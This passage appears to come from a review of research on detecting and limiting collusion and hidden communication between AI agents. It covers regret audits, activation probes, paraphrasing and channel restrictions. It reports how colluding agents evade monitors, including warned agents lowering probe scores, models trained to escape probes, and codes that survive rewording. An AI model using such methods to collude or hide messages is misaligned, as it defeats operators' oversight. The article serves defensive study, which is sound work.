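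Ghanem also argues that no black-box detector can work below a certain rate of hidden communication. The case for a fixed rate is weaker than the case for the ceiling. A monitor that reads enough messages can detect a slow code that leaves some trace in each one, while a perfectly secure scheme leaves no trace in the text even at a high rate.

Agents with a one-time pad would also defeat the first measure in the table, because the wording would no longer predict the outcome. They would find it harder to hide the link between what the sender knew and what the receiver did, because the receiver has to act on a message to benefit from it.

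### Measuring collusion by regret

Nakamura and colleagues look for collusion in the agents' choices. They use tasks in which every combination of choices has a known total reward, such as assigning software jobs to engineers' agents. An agent's regret is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside a suspected coalition minus the average regret of those inside it. Suppose two suspects have regrets of 0 and 1, and four other agents have regrets of 2, 3, 3 and 4. The averages are 0.5 and 3, so the advantage is 2.5. The auditor also calculates the overall regret, which is how far the team's reward falls short of the best possible.

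To see whether opportunity alone would lead to collusion, the researchers gave two agents in a team a private channel without suggesting that they collude. They tested 19 models. The coalition advantage increased for 11 of them, but if the channel had no effect, 11 or more would increase by chance about a third of the time. The average increase was 0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 1.19. When the instructions told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, the advantage increased for 15 models, which would rarely happen by chance.

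By contrast, the judge's scores for the agents without such instructions rose by an average of 0.51 points (0.35 to 0.71) on the 0-to-5 scale. Nakamura and colleagues interpret this as attempted collusion that the agents mostly failed to carry out. However, in one of their published examples, an agent merely claims a job that suits it and proposes to avoid duplicating work. The simplest set of judging instructions also lists secrecy as a sign of strong collusion, so the private channel itself may explain part of the increase.

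The study compares averages over repeated runs and does not set an alarm threshold, so it gives no false-alarm rate to compare with the black-box detector's. The researchers also assume that the auditor knows which agents to suspect. A team of six agents has only 15 possible pairs, but a team of 100 has 4,950. Testing every pair in the larger team with a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 50 false alarms even if all the agents were honest.

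These colluders could not learn from the detector, but some were told to be discreet. In a simulated hospital network, the researchers told coalitions to increase their own reward without reducing the team's. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies kept their own regret low, at 0.02 to 0.08, while overall regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09, the same as in honest teams. An operator who checked only how well the hospitals ran would not have noticed the collusion, but the coalition advantage was usually still positive. Colluders that knew about this measure could lower it by giving up some of their gains, whereas changing a code's wording would not reduce their gains.

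Regret is a poor test for leaks of confidential information. In the incident game, both agents did better when the secret got through, because the customer blocked the right connection. An auditor who measured the team's reward would have seen only an improvement. The method also needs a task with an explicit objective and choices whose effects appear immediately, so it suits assigning jobs better than months of open-ended work.

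### Agents that belong to different companies

All these methods are easiest to run when one operator controls every agent and keeps all the records. In the incident game, the security provider knows the secret but its customer holds the receiving agent's history, so the two companies would have to cooperate to measure the gap by replaying updates. The provider could do some of the detection alone, because its agent sees which connections the customer blocks. It would easily notice if the customer chose correctly 158 times out of 160 without being told. If it knew which model the customer used, it could then give the updates to a fresh copy to check whether their plain meaning had revealed the answer. It still could not rule out that the customer had found the malicious connection by itself.

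The host of a shared marketplace is in a better position to run the black-box detector, since bids, tool calls and timings pass through its systems. It would still need control episodes it had reason to believe were honest, and it can't see messages the agents exchange elsewhere. Regret is harder for a host to calculate. Nakamura and colleagues could calculate it because they designed the tasks and knew every agent's costs, but competing suppliers keep their costs from each other and from the platform. A regulator that could demand cost records might be able to calculate regret afterwards.

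Suppliers profit when their agents fix prices, so although they have the best access to those agents, they may have little reason to investigate them. Ghanem recommends that platforms keep audit logs with the details a detector needs, and that companies agree to verifiable attribution, which would let others confirm which agent or model produced an output. Platforms have to start these logs before anyone suspects collusion, because they cannot reconstruct the timing of messages later.

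## Detecting collusion from the models' internal activity

Audit logs record what agents write and do. An operator that runs the models on its own machines can also record their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it produces each word. Two agents may write ordinary-looking messages while their activations still reflect the plan behind them. A monitor that works from activations must be trained on examples of collusion, and those examples largely determine what it detects. It doesn't need a sample of normal text or the pair of readers that the steganographic gap compares.

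### From activations to a score

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. Rose and colleagues ran groups of four agents in which two had instructions to collude. They recorded the activations at the end of each agent's messages, in five neighbouring layers near the middle of the model. In Qwen3-32B, one of the models they used, each layer gives a list of 5,120 numbers. They rescaled every number to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, then fitted a logistic regression, which looks for the weighted sum that best separates colluders from honest agents. If *d* stands for the weights and *z* for an agent's rescaled activations, the agent's score is

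*s* = *d*₁*z*₁ + *d*₂*z*₂ + …

Suppose there were only two activations, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8. An agent with activations 2 and 1 would score 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0, and one with activations −1 and 0.5 would score −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. The higher the score, the more the agent's activations resemble those of the colluders in the training examples.

The regression finds whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may not be collusion. For instance, if the colluders also had longer instructions than the honest agents, the score might only measure instruction length.

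### When nobody knows who is colluding

Collusion involves at least two agents, and the operator usually doesn't know how many agents are colluding or which ones. The simplest rule, which Rose and colleagues call Peak Suspicion, uses the highest individual score as the score for the whole group, so four agents scoring 2.0, 1.8, 0.4 and −0.2 get a group score of 2.0. The rule works less well in large groups, because some honest agent will usually score high by chance. If honest scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, the chance that at least one exceeds 2.0 is 9% among four agents and 90% among a hundred.

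Another rule, Deception Split, assumes that exactly two of the four agents are colluding. It subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which here gives 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.8.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, avoid assuming a number by adapting a statistic first developed for finding unusual regions on a map. For each possible group of suspects, they compute

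*S* = (average inside − average outside) / √(1/*n*_in + 1/*n*_out),

where *n*_in and *n*_out are the numbers of agents inside and outside the group. The square root corrects for the fact that averages over few agents vary more. For any given size, the group with the largest *S* consists of the highest scorers, so four agents require only three calculations:

| Suspected agents | Average inside | Average outside | *S* |
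|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| 2.0 and 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.80 |
| 2.0, 1.8 and 0.4 | 1.4 | −0.2 | 1.39 |

The largest value points to the first two agents. A team of a hundred would need 99 calculations, far fewer than the 4,950 needed to test every pair. The largest *S* tends to be higher in bigger honest teams, so the operator has to set the alarm threshold using honest teams of similar size.

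Rose and colleagues propose HELIOS, a framework that treats collusion detection as a statistical test of whether no agents are colluding or some unknown subgroup is. They prove that Peak Suspicion and Deception Split are both likelihood-ratio tests under simple assumptions, such as that scores are independent and normally distributed. No rule is known to be best for every group size and signal strength. Taking the highest score over time works best when signs of collusion are rare but strong, while averaging the scores works best when the signs are faint but constant.

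They also tried three rules without such a derivation. The Asymmetry Probe feeds four summary figures, including the average and spread of the scores, into a second classifier. Sorted Concatenation uses the agents' full activations, ordered by score. Activation Alignment ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are to each other.

### Committees, pipelines and blackjack

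Rose and colleagues tested these rules on NARCBench, a benchmark with three sets of tasks. They trained the probes only on the first set, in which two colluding committee members try to steer votes on subjects such as organ transplants, hiring and audits. Of the 50 scenarios, they kept the 36 in which both colluders visibly coordinated and voted as instructed.

The second set, called transfer, changes the type of work. Agents review code, recommend shares, release software, edit a knowledge base, write research reports or cover news stories. The third set is the blackjack game with the card counter and its betting partner. In both sets, the colluders again have instructions to collude and a private channel.

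The table shows the AUROC for each of four models that anyone can download, all of them released in 2024 or 2025.

| Model | Transfer, best rule | Blackjack, best rule | Blackjack, worst rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

(GPT-OSS produced usable collusion in only three of the six kinds of transfer task.)

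A probe trained on committee votes separated collusive blackjack games from honest ones almost perfectly, although every pair of colluders had invented its own code. However, the best rule differs between models and tasks. Activation Alignment reached an AUROC of 0.99 for GPT-OSS, but for Qwen it was at chance on the transfer tasks, with an AUROC of 0.48. The researchers could identify the best rule only after seeing the results, whereas an operator would have to choose one in advance.

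Doubling the number of Qwen agents to eight, still with two colluders, also lowered Peak Suspicion's AUROC on the transfer tasks from 0.84 to 0.51. Four more honest agents create more chances for a high score, but that alone would not cause such a large drop. Detection in blackjack stayed nearly perfect.

To compare the probes with monitoring that relies only on text, the researchers gave two language-model judges transcripts of the 20 collusive and 20 honest blackjack games.

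| Judge | Help the judge received | Collusive games flagged | Honest games flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description of card counting | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description and card-counting examples | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Committee examples | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description of card counting | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description and card-counting examples | 20 | 0 |
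| Claude Sonnet 5 | Committee examples | 11 | 0 |

The committee examples give the fairest comparison with the probes, which had also learned from committees. Given those examples, Claude caught 11 of the 20 collusive games. Its perfect result with card-counting examples shows that the table talk contained enough evidence for a capable reader that knew what to look for. The examples used different codes from the games, so Claude had not simply memorised the codes.

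The comparison still favours the probes because the judges had to give a verdict on each game, whereas an AUROC of 1.00 means only that some threshold would separate the two kinds of game. An operator would have to find that threshold without having seen a collusive blackjack game. The test is also too small to establish a low false-alarm rate. A monitor that raised no false alarms in 20 honest games could still raise them in up to about 14% of honest games in the long run.

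If a code works, the partner's bets should rise and fall with the count. The correlation between the two averaged 0.42, but it was zero or negative in four of the 20 games, so the partner apparently got nothing useful from the signals in those games. The best rules still ranked nearly every collusive game above every honest one, so they must have responded to something other than successful communication, such as the attempt to signal or the instruction to do so.

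### Checking what the probe responds to

In these tests, every colluder had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did. Rose and colleagues kept the instruction out of the messages all agents received before their final answers, and varied names, styles and settings so that no single phrase would mark a colluder. But the instruction was still in the colluders' system prompt, the text a model reads first, so it could affect every later activation. The researchers acknowledge they cannot verify that the probe responds to how an agent understands its role rather than to the text of its prompt.

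As a check, they trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as it should. But neither half had received the instruction, so this check could not show whether the main probe was responding to the instruction.

Mohsin and Rahman ran a more direct test with Qwen3-14B agents in committees of three to eight. They compared 1,000 attempts at collusion with 1,900 episodes with no such attempt. In 300 of the honest episodes, some agents received the same instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus a note that they had decided not to collude, and they refused. In another 600, agents used a private channel for honest coordination. Every instruction came in five wordings, and the researchers tested each probe only on scenarios and wordings absent from its training data.

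They found three flaws in how researchers had evaluated collusion monitors, and propose a control for each.

If researchers count an attempt as collusion only when the colluders vote for their target, anyone who can see the votes can identify the successful attempts. A rule that flagged any episode with a vote for the target reached an AUROC of 0.990, but it could detect nothing before the vote. The AUROC of language-model judges fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when they had to decide before the vote. Researchers can control for this by scoring every attempt, including failed ones, before the outcome is known.

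It is unclear how far this criticism applies to the original committee results, because Rose and colleagues describe taking the activations from the three rounds of discussion in one appendix and from the final recommendation in another. But they did discard attempts in which the colluders voted differently, so their committee results cover only collusion that went to plan.

**Detectors can pick up whether an agent received a special instruction instead of whether it is colluding.** When Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe by the published method on their own data, it could not separate colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46, about the same as guessing). They found the same problem in their reconstruction of AcMAS, a detector that flags agents whose activations differ from normal ones. It flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers, but only 19% of agents with no special instruction.

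One remedy is to include refusers among the honest examples in training. A probe trained this way separated colluders from refusers perfectly (AUROC 1.00) and caught 86% of attempts before the vote at a 1% false-alarm rate. But the refusers' prompts contained a note that the colluders' prompts lacked, so the researchers removed the instruction, the note and the private messages, then had the model process the same public messages again. The AUROC fell to 0.61. On a code-review task and with two other models, it fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.80.

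Removing the instruction also gives the probe inputs unlike those it was trained on, which could explain part of the drop. A second result supports the same interpretation and doesn't have this problem. In some episodes, colluders received the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted for the target. The probe flagged 59% of these episodes, compared with 90% of those in which the colluders acted. To control for the instruction's effect, a study can include agents that refuse the instruction and repeat the test with the instruction removed.

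**The public record may contain little to read.** A probe can look much better than a monitor that reads messages simply because the colluders have said nothing revealing. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. To estimate how much any reader could learn, Mohsin and Rahman had a model label the option that each message supported, and people who labelled a sample agreed with it almost every time. A classifier given every agent's position in every round caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. A study can control for this by measuring how much the messages could reveal before claiming that probes detect collusion better than text monitors do.

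Three ordinary text monitors in the same study exceeded this supposed 5% ceiling, catching between 18% and 25%, presumably because they also used tone and phrasing. The probe caught 86%, but unlike the monitors, it had indirect access to the instruction. In the blackjack games, however, the evidence was in the public text, and the right examples were enough for Claude to find it.

### Decisions and trained-in goals

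Mohsin and Rahman looked for signs of the decision itself by giving agents the collusion instruction and telling them they could choose whether to join. 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. The researchers trained a probe on clear cases of each. The probe couldn't use the instruction to tell the groups apart, because every agent had received it. In new scenarios, it separated joiners from refusers with an AUROC of 0.98. On the colluders and refusers from the main experiment, with the instruction removed, its AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the earlier probe.

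Neither figure proves that a hidden decision shows up in the activations. In the 0.98 test, an agent's context included private messages in which it had often agreed to take part, and the probe's worst false alarms came from honest agents that had agreed to coordinate in private. In the 0.73 test, the same model processed every message without the instruction or the private discussion. The activations could therefore differ only because the public messages did, and a good enough reader of those messages could in principle do equally well.

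In a stronger test, the researchers trained the model to collude rather than instructing it to. They fine-tuned one copy on colluders' replies, with the instruction to collude removed, and another on honest coordinators' replies. They then placed both copies in ten new scenarios where no prompt mentioned collusion. In a pilot, the first copy voted for the unfair option 96% of the time and the second never did. The probe trained on instructed colluders and refusers distinguished the two copies with an AUROC of 0.995, or 0.991 on messages written before any colluder had argued for its option in public.

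This shows that a probe can respond to something other than an instruction, although that may be traces of the colluders' style in the fine-tuned model rather than a goal. It also shows that a high AUROC does not guarantee reliable detection in use. With the threshold from the earlier experiments, the probe flagged every collusive run, but it also flagged 21% of runs with the honestly trained copy and 28% with the original model. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms here but found only 14% of the collusive runs.

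The researchers then changed the activations directly. When they erased the pattern that the probe measures from colluders' activations during writing, successful collusion fell from 41% to 26%, whereas erasing a random pattern had no such effect. Adding the pattern to refusers did not make them collude. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that their probes mostly detect an active collusive goal that the agent has not refused, whatever its source, and to a lesser extent a decision to act. Their probe did no better than chance at detecting collusion that nobody had ordered.

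A probe that mainly responds to an instruction can still help an operator find instructions it didn't write, such as one an outsider has slipped into a document or web page that an agent reads. The probe caught 86% of attempts, while a simple text classifier with access to the agents' prompts and private messages caught 49%, because the probe detected the instruction in new wordings.

### What an alarm is worth

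The probe trained on free choices caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. This was the best result among several versions, and the researchers describe these comparisons as exploratory. Adding more examples of agents joining in did not improve the probe.

Nobody knows how common collusion is. If it occurs in one episode in a thousand, as in the earlier black-box detector example, then 100 of 100,000 episodes are collusive, and the monitor catches 45 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 innocent episodes, or 999. Only 45 of the 1,044 alarms, about 4%, are real.

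| Monitor | Collusive episodes caught | Innocent episodes flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% caught, 1% false alarms | 45 | 999 | 4% |
| 100% caught, 1% false alarms | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| 24% caught, 0.1% false alarms | 24 | 100 | 19% |

The last row shows the same probe with a stricter threshold. At 45% recall, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.045% for half of the alarms to be real. An operator would need more than 2,000 honest episodes to set such a threshold.

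When only 4% of alarms are correct, an alarm doesn't justify shutting an agent down, but reviewers can use the alarms to decide what to read first. If they checked the 1,044 flagged episodes, they would find 45% of the collusion by reading about 1% of the traffic.

The false-alarm rate may also change when the task changes. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their strongest probe between committees and code review, a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate produced a rate of 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. The probe still ranked episodes well, so the operator could correct the rate by resetting the threshold on honest episodes from the new task.

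A monitor can also reduce false alarms by accumulating evidence over many messages. Rose and colleagues describe a rule in which the monitor starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it after each round by a number that reflects how suspicious the round was. This number must average no more than 1 when nobody is colluding. The chance that the running value ever reaches 100 in an honest episode is then at most 1%, however often the operator checks it. They left testing this rule on their benchmark to later work.

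The live alarm that Mohsin and Rahman tested caught 93% of collusion attempts during the discussion, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. It usually went off in the round when the instruction arrived, before the colluders had done much, which again suggests that it was responding to the instruction.

### Agents that know about the probe, and models trained to escape it

Agents may behave differently if they know that somebody is examining their activations. Das, Ponde and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You Can't Escape Your Own Activations* by telling colluding agents that a probe was monitoring their activations. According to Rose and colleagues, the probe still ranked colluders above honest agents about as well as before, but at a fixed threshold it could miss many more colluders.

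This can happen when all the scores fall together. Suppose colluders score about 4, honest agents score about 0, and the threshold is 3. If a warning lowers every score by 1.5, the colluders score 2.5 and no longer raise an alarm, although the gap between the groups is as large as before. Mohsin and Rahman found a similar effect when they told all the agents about the monitor. The share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 71%, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to try to evade it. False alarms almost disappeared, and resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. An operator could make the same correction if honest agents' scores fell too, but couldn't tell from honest traffic that it was needed if only the colluders' scores fell.

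Training a model to avoid detection is a harder test than putting a warning in its prompt. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models to hide secret data from a prompt inside ordinary-looking answers. They used linear probes and small neural networks to reconstruct the secret from each model's activations. They flagged a model if the reconstruction was better than one from the unmodified model at every layer examined.

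| Test | Models flagged by the linear probe | Models flagged by the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Original fine-tuned models | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| After further training against linear probes | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| The same adapted models, with narrow test prompts | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Each probe missed a different model in the first test, so together they flagged all five. After the models had adapted to the linear probe through training, the neural-network probe failed too, although it had not been used in that training. An operator therefore can't assume that a second kind of probe will catch what the first one misses.

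Westphal and colleagues restored detection by changing the test prompts. The new prompts all followed one sentence pattern and differed in only a few words, which left less incidental variation to mask the secret. The models' training had not included this narrower test, so the result doesn't show that the test would still work if the models were adapted again. The method also requires known secrets and the unmodified model for comparison, so it is better suited to checking a model before use than to monitoring agents at work.

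### Access to every agent

All these methods need activations, and the rules for groups need them from every agent. Operators that run their own models can collect them. Rose and colleagues also point to outside evaluators, who sometimes get access before a model's release, and to providers of closed models, who can run probes on their customers' behalf. Each model needs its own probe, so a group that mixes models needs several, and their scores must be on a common scale.

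When agents belong to different companies, each may see only one member of a colluding pair. In the incident game, the security provider could probe the agent that wrote the updates and the customer could probe the agent that read them, but neither would have both scores. The combining rules compare agents with each other, and Mohsin and Rahman found that a single colluder was the hardest case to detect even when the monitor could see the whole group.

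Companies could share each agent's score and keep its activations private. A platform that hosted all the agents could then combine the scores, but it would have to trust every company to report them honestly, even one that profits from its agent's collusion.

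## Rewording messages and narrowing the channel

A company that can't rely on other companies' probe scores still controls what reaches its own agents. It can reword every message before delivery, or accept only messages in a fixed form. Both measures can be used without first detecting a hidden message, so they can work against codes that leave no statistical trace. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) warns that such codes may completely evade monitoring that leaves messages unchanged. It calls for designs that put an explicit limit on the harm undetected communication can do.

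### How rewording works

Paraphrasing puts a separate model between the sender and the receiver. The operator's software intercepts each message and has this model reword it without changing its meaning. The receiver gets only the reworded message, and the sender's context still contains only the original.

Suppose the sender writes "Thanks" for yes and "Thank you" for no. If the rewriter picks one of the two at random, the receiver learns nothing. If the rewriter keeps the sender's choice 80% of the time, each message still conveys about 0.28 bits. If the sender repeats its answer in five messages, a receiver that goes with the majority will be right 94% of the time. A rewriter that leaves traces of the original wording therefore slows a code down but doesn't stop it. Motwani and colleagues cite work that used error correction, a more efficient kind of repetition, to send perfectly secure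 hidden messages that survived simple rewording.

### What perfect rewording leaves

Motwani and colleagues also prove an upper limit on what can get through an ideal rewriter, which keeps a message's meaning but leaves no trace of its original wording. They treat writing as two steps. In a situation *x*, an agent first picks something to say from a distribution *h*(*x*), then picks a wording for it. An ideal rewriter works out what the agent meant and draws a fresh wording, so the delivered text depends on the original only through its meaning. The hidden information that gets through is then at most

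*H*(*h*(*x*)),

the semantic entropy, which measures how much free choice the agent has over what to say.

If every text has only one meaning, the entropy of a text is the sum of two parts:

*H*(text) = *H*(meaning) + *H*(wording | meaning).

If a monitor only reads messages, the whole sum remains available for hidden messages. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) derives this result for the classical theory. An ideal rewriter removes the second part of the sum.

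Suppose a reviewing agent lists three faults in the order the writing agent should fix them. The rewriter has to keep that order because it matters. Three faults have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders, and if all six are equally likely, the choice of order can carry log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits. If each order also has 64 equally likely wordings, the report can carry 8.58 bits before rewording and 2.58 after. Sending a 128-bit password would then take about 50 reworded reports. Longer lists can carry much more, since ten faults have about 3.6 million possible orders, or 21.8 bits.

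Real agents would probably not reach this upper bound. Motwani and colleagues point out that one sentence can have several meanings ("she has wings" may describe a bird or be a metaphor), and that practical hiding schemes waste some capacity.

The bound also assumes that a colluding agent keeps to its normal habits. Suppose honest reviewers list faults in order of severity 95% of the time and use each of the other five orders 1% of the time. The semantic entropy is only 0.40 bits. A colluding reviewer could use all six orders equally and send the full 2.58 bits through the rewriter, but a monitor that counted the orders would soon notice. Rewording leaves the sender fewer places to hide information, and statistical monitoring limits how freely it can use the ones that remain.

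A rewriter could remove more hidden information by changing the meaning, for example by putting the faults in a standard order, but it would need to know the task well enough to tell a useful order from an arbitrary one. Motwani and colleagues note that an agent's order of work may depend on events the monitor can't see, so the monitor can't tell whether the order has a legitimate reason. Changing the meaning also leaves the two agents with different records of what one told the other, which can disrupt later work. Rewording also delays every message, even when it does no other harm.

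### Codes in form and codes in meaning

Anwar and colleagues tested two rewriters on the loan summaries in which they had planted six codes for an applicant's nationality. Both rewriters were the same model with different instructions. Under the lighter instructions, it had to keep the structure and every detail. Under the aggressive ones, it had to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure while preserving the meaning. The table shows how often the receiver, which had learned the code, still gave the right decision.

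| What varied with nationality | No rewording | Light rewording | Aggressive rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of headings | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Style of lists | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Choice between two words | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Grammatical voice | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Invented risk categories | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

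The last two codes carry their signal in what the summary claims, so they survived almost intact even though 68% and 83% of the two-word sequences in the aggressive rewriter's summaries were new. The heading code survived light rewording because the rewriter had instructions to keep the structure. An ordinary program that put every heading in the same style would remove that code without changing the content.

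The 38% accuracy for word choice overstates how much of the signal was removed. If English and Welsh applicants were equally common, a receiver that reversed its answers would be right 62% of the time. Some of the signal would then have survived in altered form, and a receiver with feedback could learn to read it.

Accuracy may also have dropped because the rewriter damaged facts the receiver needed. Anwar and colleagues had the rewriting model compare 600 summaries with its own aggressive rewrites, and it marked 16% as having lost or changed relevant content. It may have missed some of its own mistakes. In the rewrites, $11,457 became "more than $11,000", and annual expenses became monthly expenses of the same amount, a twelvefold error. On 2,000 summaries with no code in them, aggressive rewording raised accuracy from 71% to 74% on applications that should succeed but lowered it from 67%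 to 59% on those that should fail, because vaguer figures hid the reasons for refusal. Light rewording preserved the content of 97% of summaries, but it reliably removed only one of the six codes.

The researchers had trained these codes into the models. Codes that arise on their own may be less sharply defined and easier to disrupt.

A rewriter can also expose a code instead of destroying it. In the earlier task where models tracked a coin with code words, Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to reword the reasoning. They rewarded it for keeping a small gap between how much the receiver and an outside reader gained from the text, and penalised it for changing the receiver's answer. The model nearly closed the gap by making the reasoning clearer to the outside reader. This method would suit an operator that wants to read its agents' messages, but the training requires a suspected code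 and a question with known answers.

### Agents that learn through the rewriter

Dineen and colleagues added rewording to their incident game, in which one agent learns to signal a confidential finding to another through public updates. After the monitor had approved an update, a separate copy of GPT-5.6 Sol reworded it, seeing only the update and the public report. The researchers told neither agent about the rewording.

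They first applied it to the final updates of ten pairs that already had a working code. The receivers' correct decisions fell from 158 of 160 (98.8%) to 72 (45%), where guessing would give 25%. The decline was statistically significant in nine of the ten games.

The researchers then ran three new pairs with rewording from the first exchange onward. The receiver could now learn what the reworded updates meant, and the sender could learn which of its own wordings led to success. At round 20, all three were behind matched pairs that played without rewording. By round 60, they had reached 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%, compared with 100% for each matched pair.

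These percentages can overstate how much information got through, since guessing alone would score 25%. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, estimate how many bits survive rewording from the share *f* of *n*-bit messages that the receiver decodes perfectly:

*C* = *n* − *f* log₂(1/*f*) − (1 − *f*) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − *f*)].

The formula treats a message the receiver gets wrong as carrying no information, so its estimate is low. In the incident game *n* is 2, because there are four possible findings.

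| Condition | Correct decisions | Estimated bits per update |
|---|---|---|
| Established code, no rewording | 98.8% | 1.88 |
| Established code, final updates reworded | 45% | 0.14 |
| Rewording from the start | 75%, 87.5%, 87.5% | 0.79, 1.26, 1.26 |
| Matched pairs, no rewording | 100%, 100%, 100% | 2.00 |

Suddenly introducing rewording removed about 93% of the information, but pairs of agents that learned with the rewriter in place still got between 40% and 63% of the maximum through. An operator that tested the rewriter only on an established code would greatly overestimate its protection. The test has to use agents that can learn while the defence is running, and it has to last at least as many rounds as the agents will work together.

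The evidence comes from only three pairs, with 16 final decisions each, and the rewriter often changed the meaning of messages. In 45 of the 160 rewritten final updates, it described logs that were available or awaiting review as under active review. It made this error 74 times in the three games with rewording from the start. Such an error can help a code if one of the sender's wordings triggers it and another doesn't, because the difference in wording then becomes a difference in meaning.

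Changes to the facts don't explain the drop in correct decisions in the first test. In the 28 cases where both the original and the rewrite were faithful to the report, correct decisions fell from 28 to 12, about as steeply as in the whole set. For the pairs that learned through the rewriter, only ten final decisions involved faithful texts. The receiver got nine of these right, compared with six when it read a standard reply instead. Ten cases are too few to show whether agents could learn a code through a rewriter that never changed a fact.

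An evaluation also needs to measure how rewording affects legitimate work. Roger and Greenblatt propose comparing a model's score on its task before and after rewording, and also recording its score when it isn't hiding anything. This last score matters because training would tend to remove a code that made the model noticeably worse at its task.

### Restricting what agents can send

Operators can also narrow the channel by giving agents fewer choices. Each restriction blocks some codes and leaves others.

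| Restriction | What it removes | What remains | Cost in useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed forms and vocabularies | Codes in wording and layout | Choices between options that are equally defensible | Agents can't report what the form didn't anticipate |
| Limits on length | Long hidden messages in a single text | Secrets of a few bits | Less explanation and context |
| Limits on the number of messages | Much of the total capacity, and chances to learn a code | Codes the agents share from the start | Fewer chances to correct misunderstandings |
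| Limits on memory between rounds | Codes learned from experience | Focal and prearranged codes | Agents forget useful lessons about the job and each other |
| Limits on tools and shared storage | Codes that need calculation, and messages left in files | Simple codes in ordinary text | Agents can't do tasks that need the tools |
| Information-flow control | Direct transfer of labelled secrets | Signals in the order and timing of actions | The software blocks some legitimate tasks |

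A fixed form has a capacity that anyone can calculate. If each form can be filled in *m* different ways, then *T* forms can hide at most

*T* log₂ *m* bits.

Suppose the reviewing agent chooses one of three verdicts, one of three priorities and one of eight reasons. There are 3 × 3 × 8 = 72 possible reviews, so each review can carry up to 6.17 bits. A hundred reviews can carry up to 617 bits, enough for four 128-bit passwords.

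The operator can reduce this a good deal by checking the answers, because the amount an agent can hide depends more on its discretion in filling in the form than on the number of boxes. If the operator can verify the verdict and the priority, only the reason is free, and the total falls to 300 bits. If only two of the eight reasons typically apply to a patch, an agent that must also give a true reason can hide only 100 bits.

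By this measure, the form in Dineen and colleagues' sentence game was badly designed. The sender chose among four sentences that were all true summaries of the same report, and so could convey two bits a round without saying anything false. A single approved sentence would have given the receiver as much information about the report and left the sender no choice of wording.

Allowing only approved words is safer than banning particular ones. Anwar and colleagues describe an experiment in which training penalised certain expressions, and the model replaced them with equivalents such as "S/D" for "Same/Different". Senders in the incident game also had to avoid digits and a list of prohibited terms and keep to 20 words, yet most of the Sol and Terra pairs built almost perfect codes. A length limit can make it impractical to leak a document in one message, but it can't prevent agents from sending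 a two-bit secret.

A limit on the number of messages may be more useful when combined with rewording. The three pairs that learned through the rewriter were still behind at round 20, so a partnership that ended there would have leaked less. An operator could rotate partners for the same reason, as long as the new partner doesn't inherit the old one's history. These measures don't affect a focal code, which works from the first message.

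It is unclear how short an agent's memory would have to be to prevent learned codes. Eight rounds of history were enough to read an established code in the incident game, but learning one may take more. Agents that can write notes to a shared file could also get around a limit on conversation history.

Motwani and colleagues recommend letting agents connect only to outside services whose integrity the operator can verify, because other services could supply encryption or act as channels themselves. This wouldn't have stopped the agents in the incident game, which hid their messages without outside tools. Motwani and colleagues also suggest filtering descriptions of steganography out of the training data. But thorough filtering is hard and can make a model worse at other things, and an agent may still learn a technique while it works.

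### Information-flow control

A more systematic approach restricts who may receive data even after an agent has read it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes a system that labels every piece of data with who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several sources inherits all their restrictions. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Before the agent sends a message, a program checks the label against the list of recipients and blocks the message if any of them lacks permission. The program doesn't need to interpret the text, so hiding information in a code doesn't help it get past the check.

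In the incident game, this rule would stop the leak completely. The sender has read the confidential finding, so everything it writes afterwards carries the finding's label, and the program would block all its updates to the customer, including harmless ones. The operator could then give the public report to a different agent that has never seen the finding. That agent can write the update just as well, and it can't reveal the finding through its choice of words.

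Many tasks can't be divided so neatly. Dineen and colleagues imagine two agents coordinating a military evacuation. One knows the enemy's positions, and the other plans the routes but isn't cleared to know those positions. Any useful advice the first agent gives about the routes has to depend on the enemy's positions, so the operator must either block the advice or make an exception for it.

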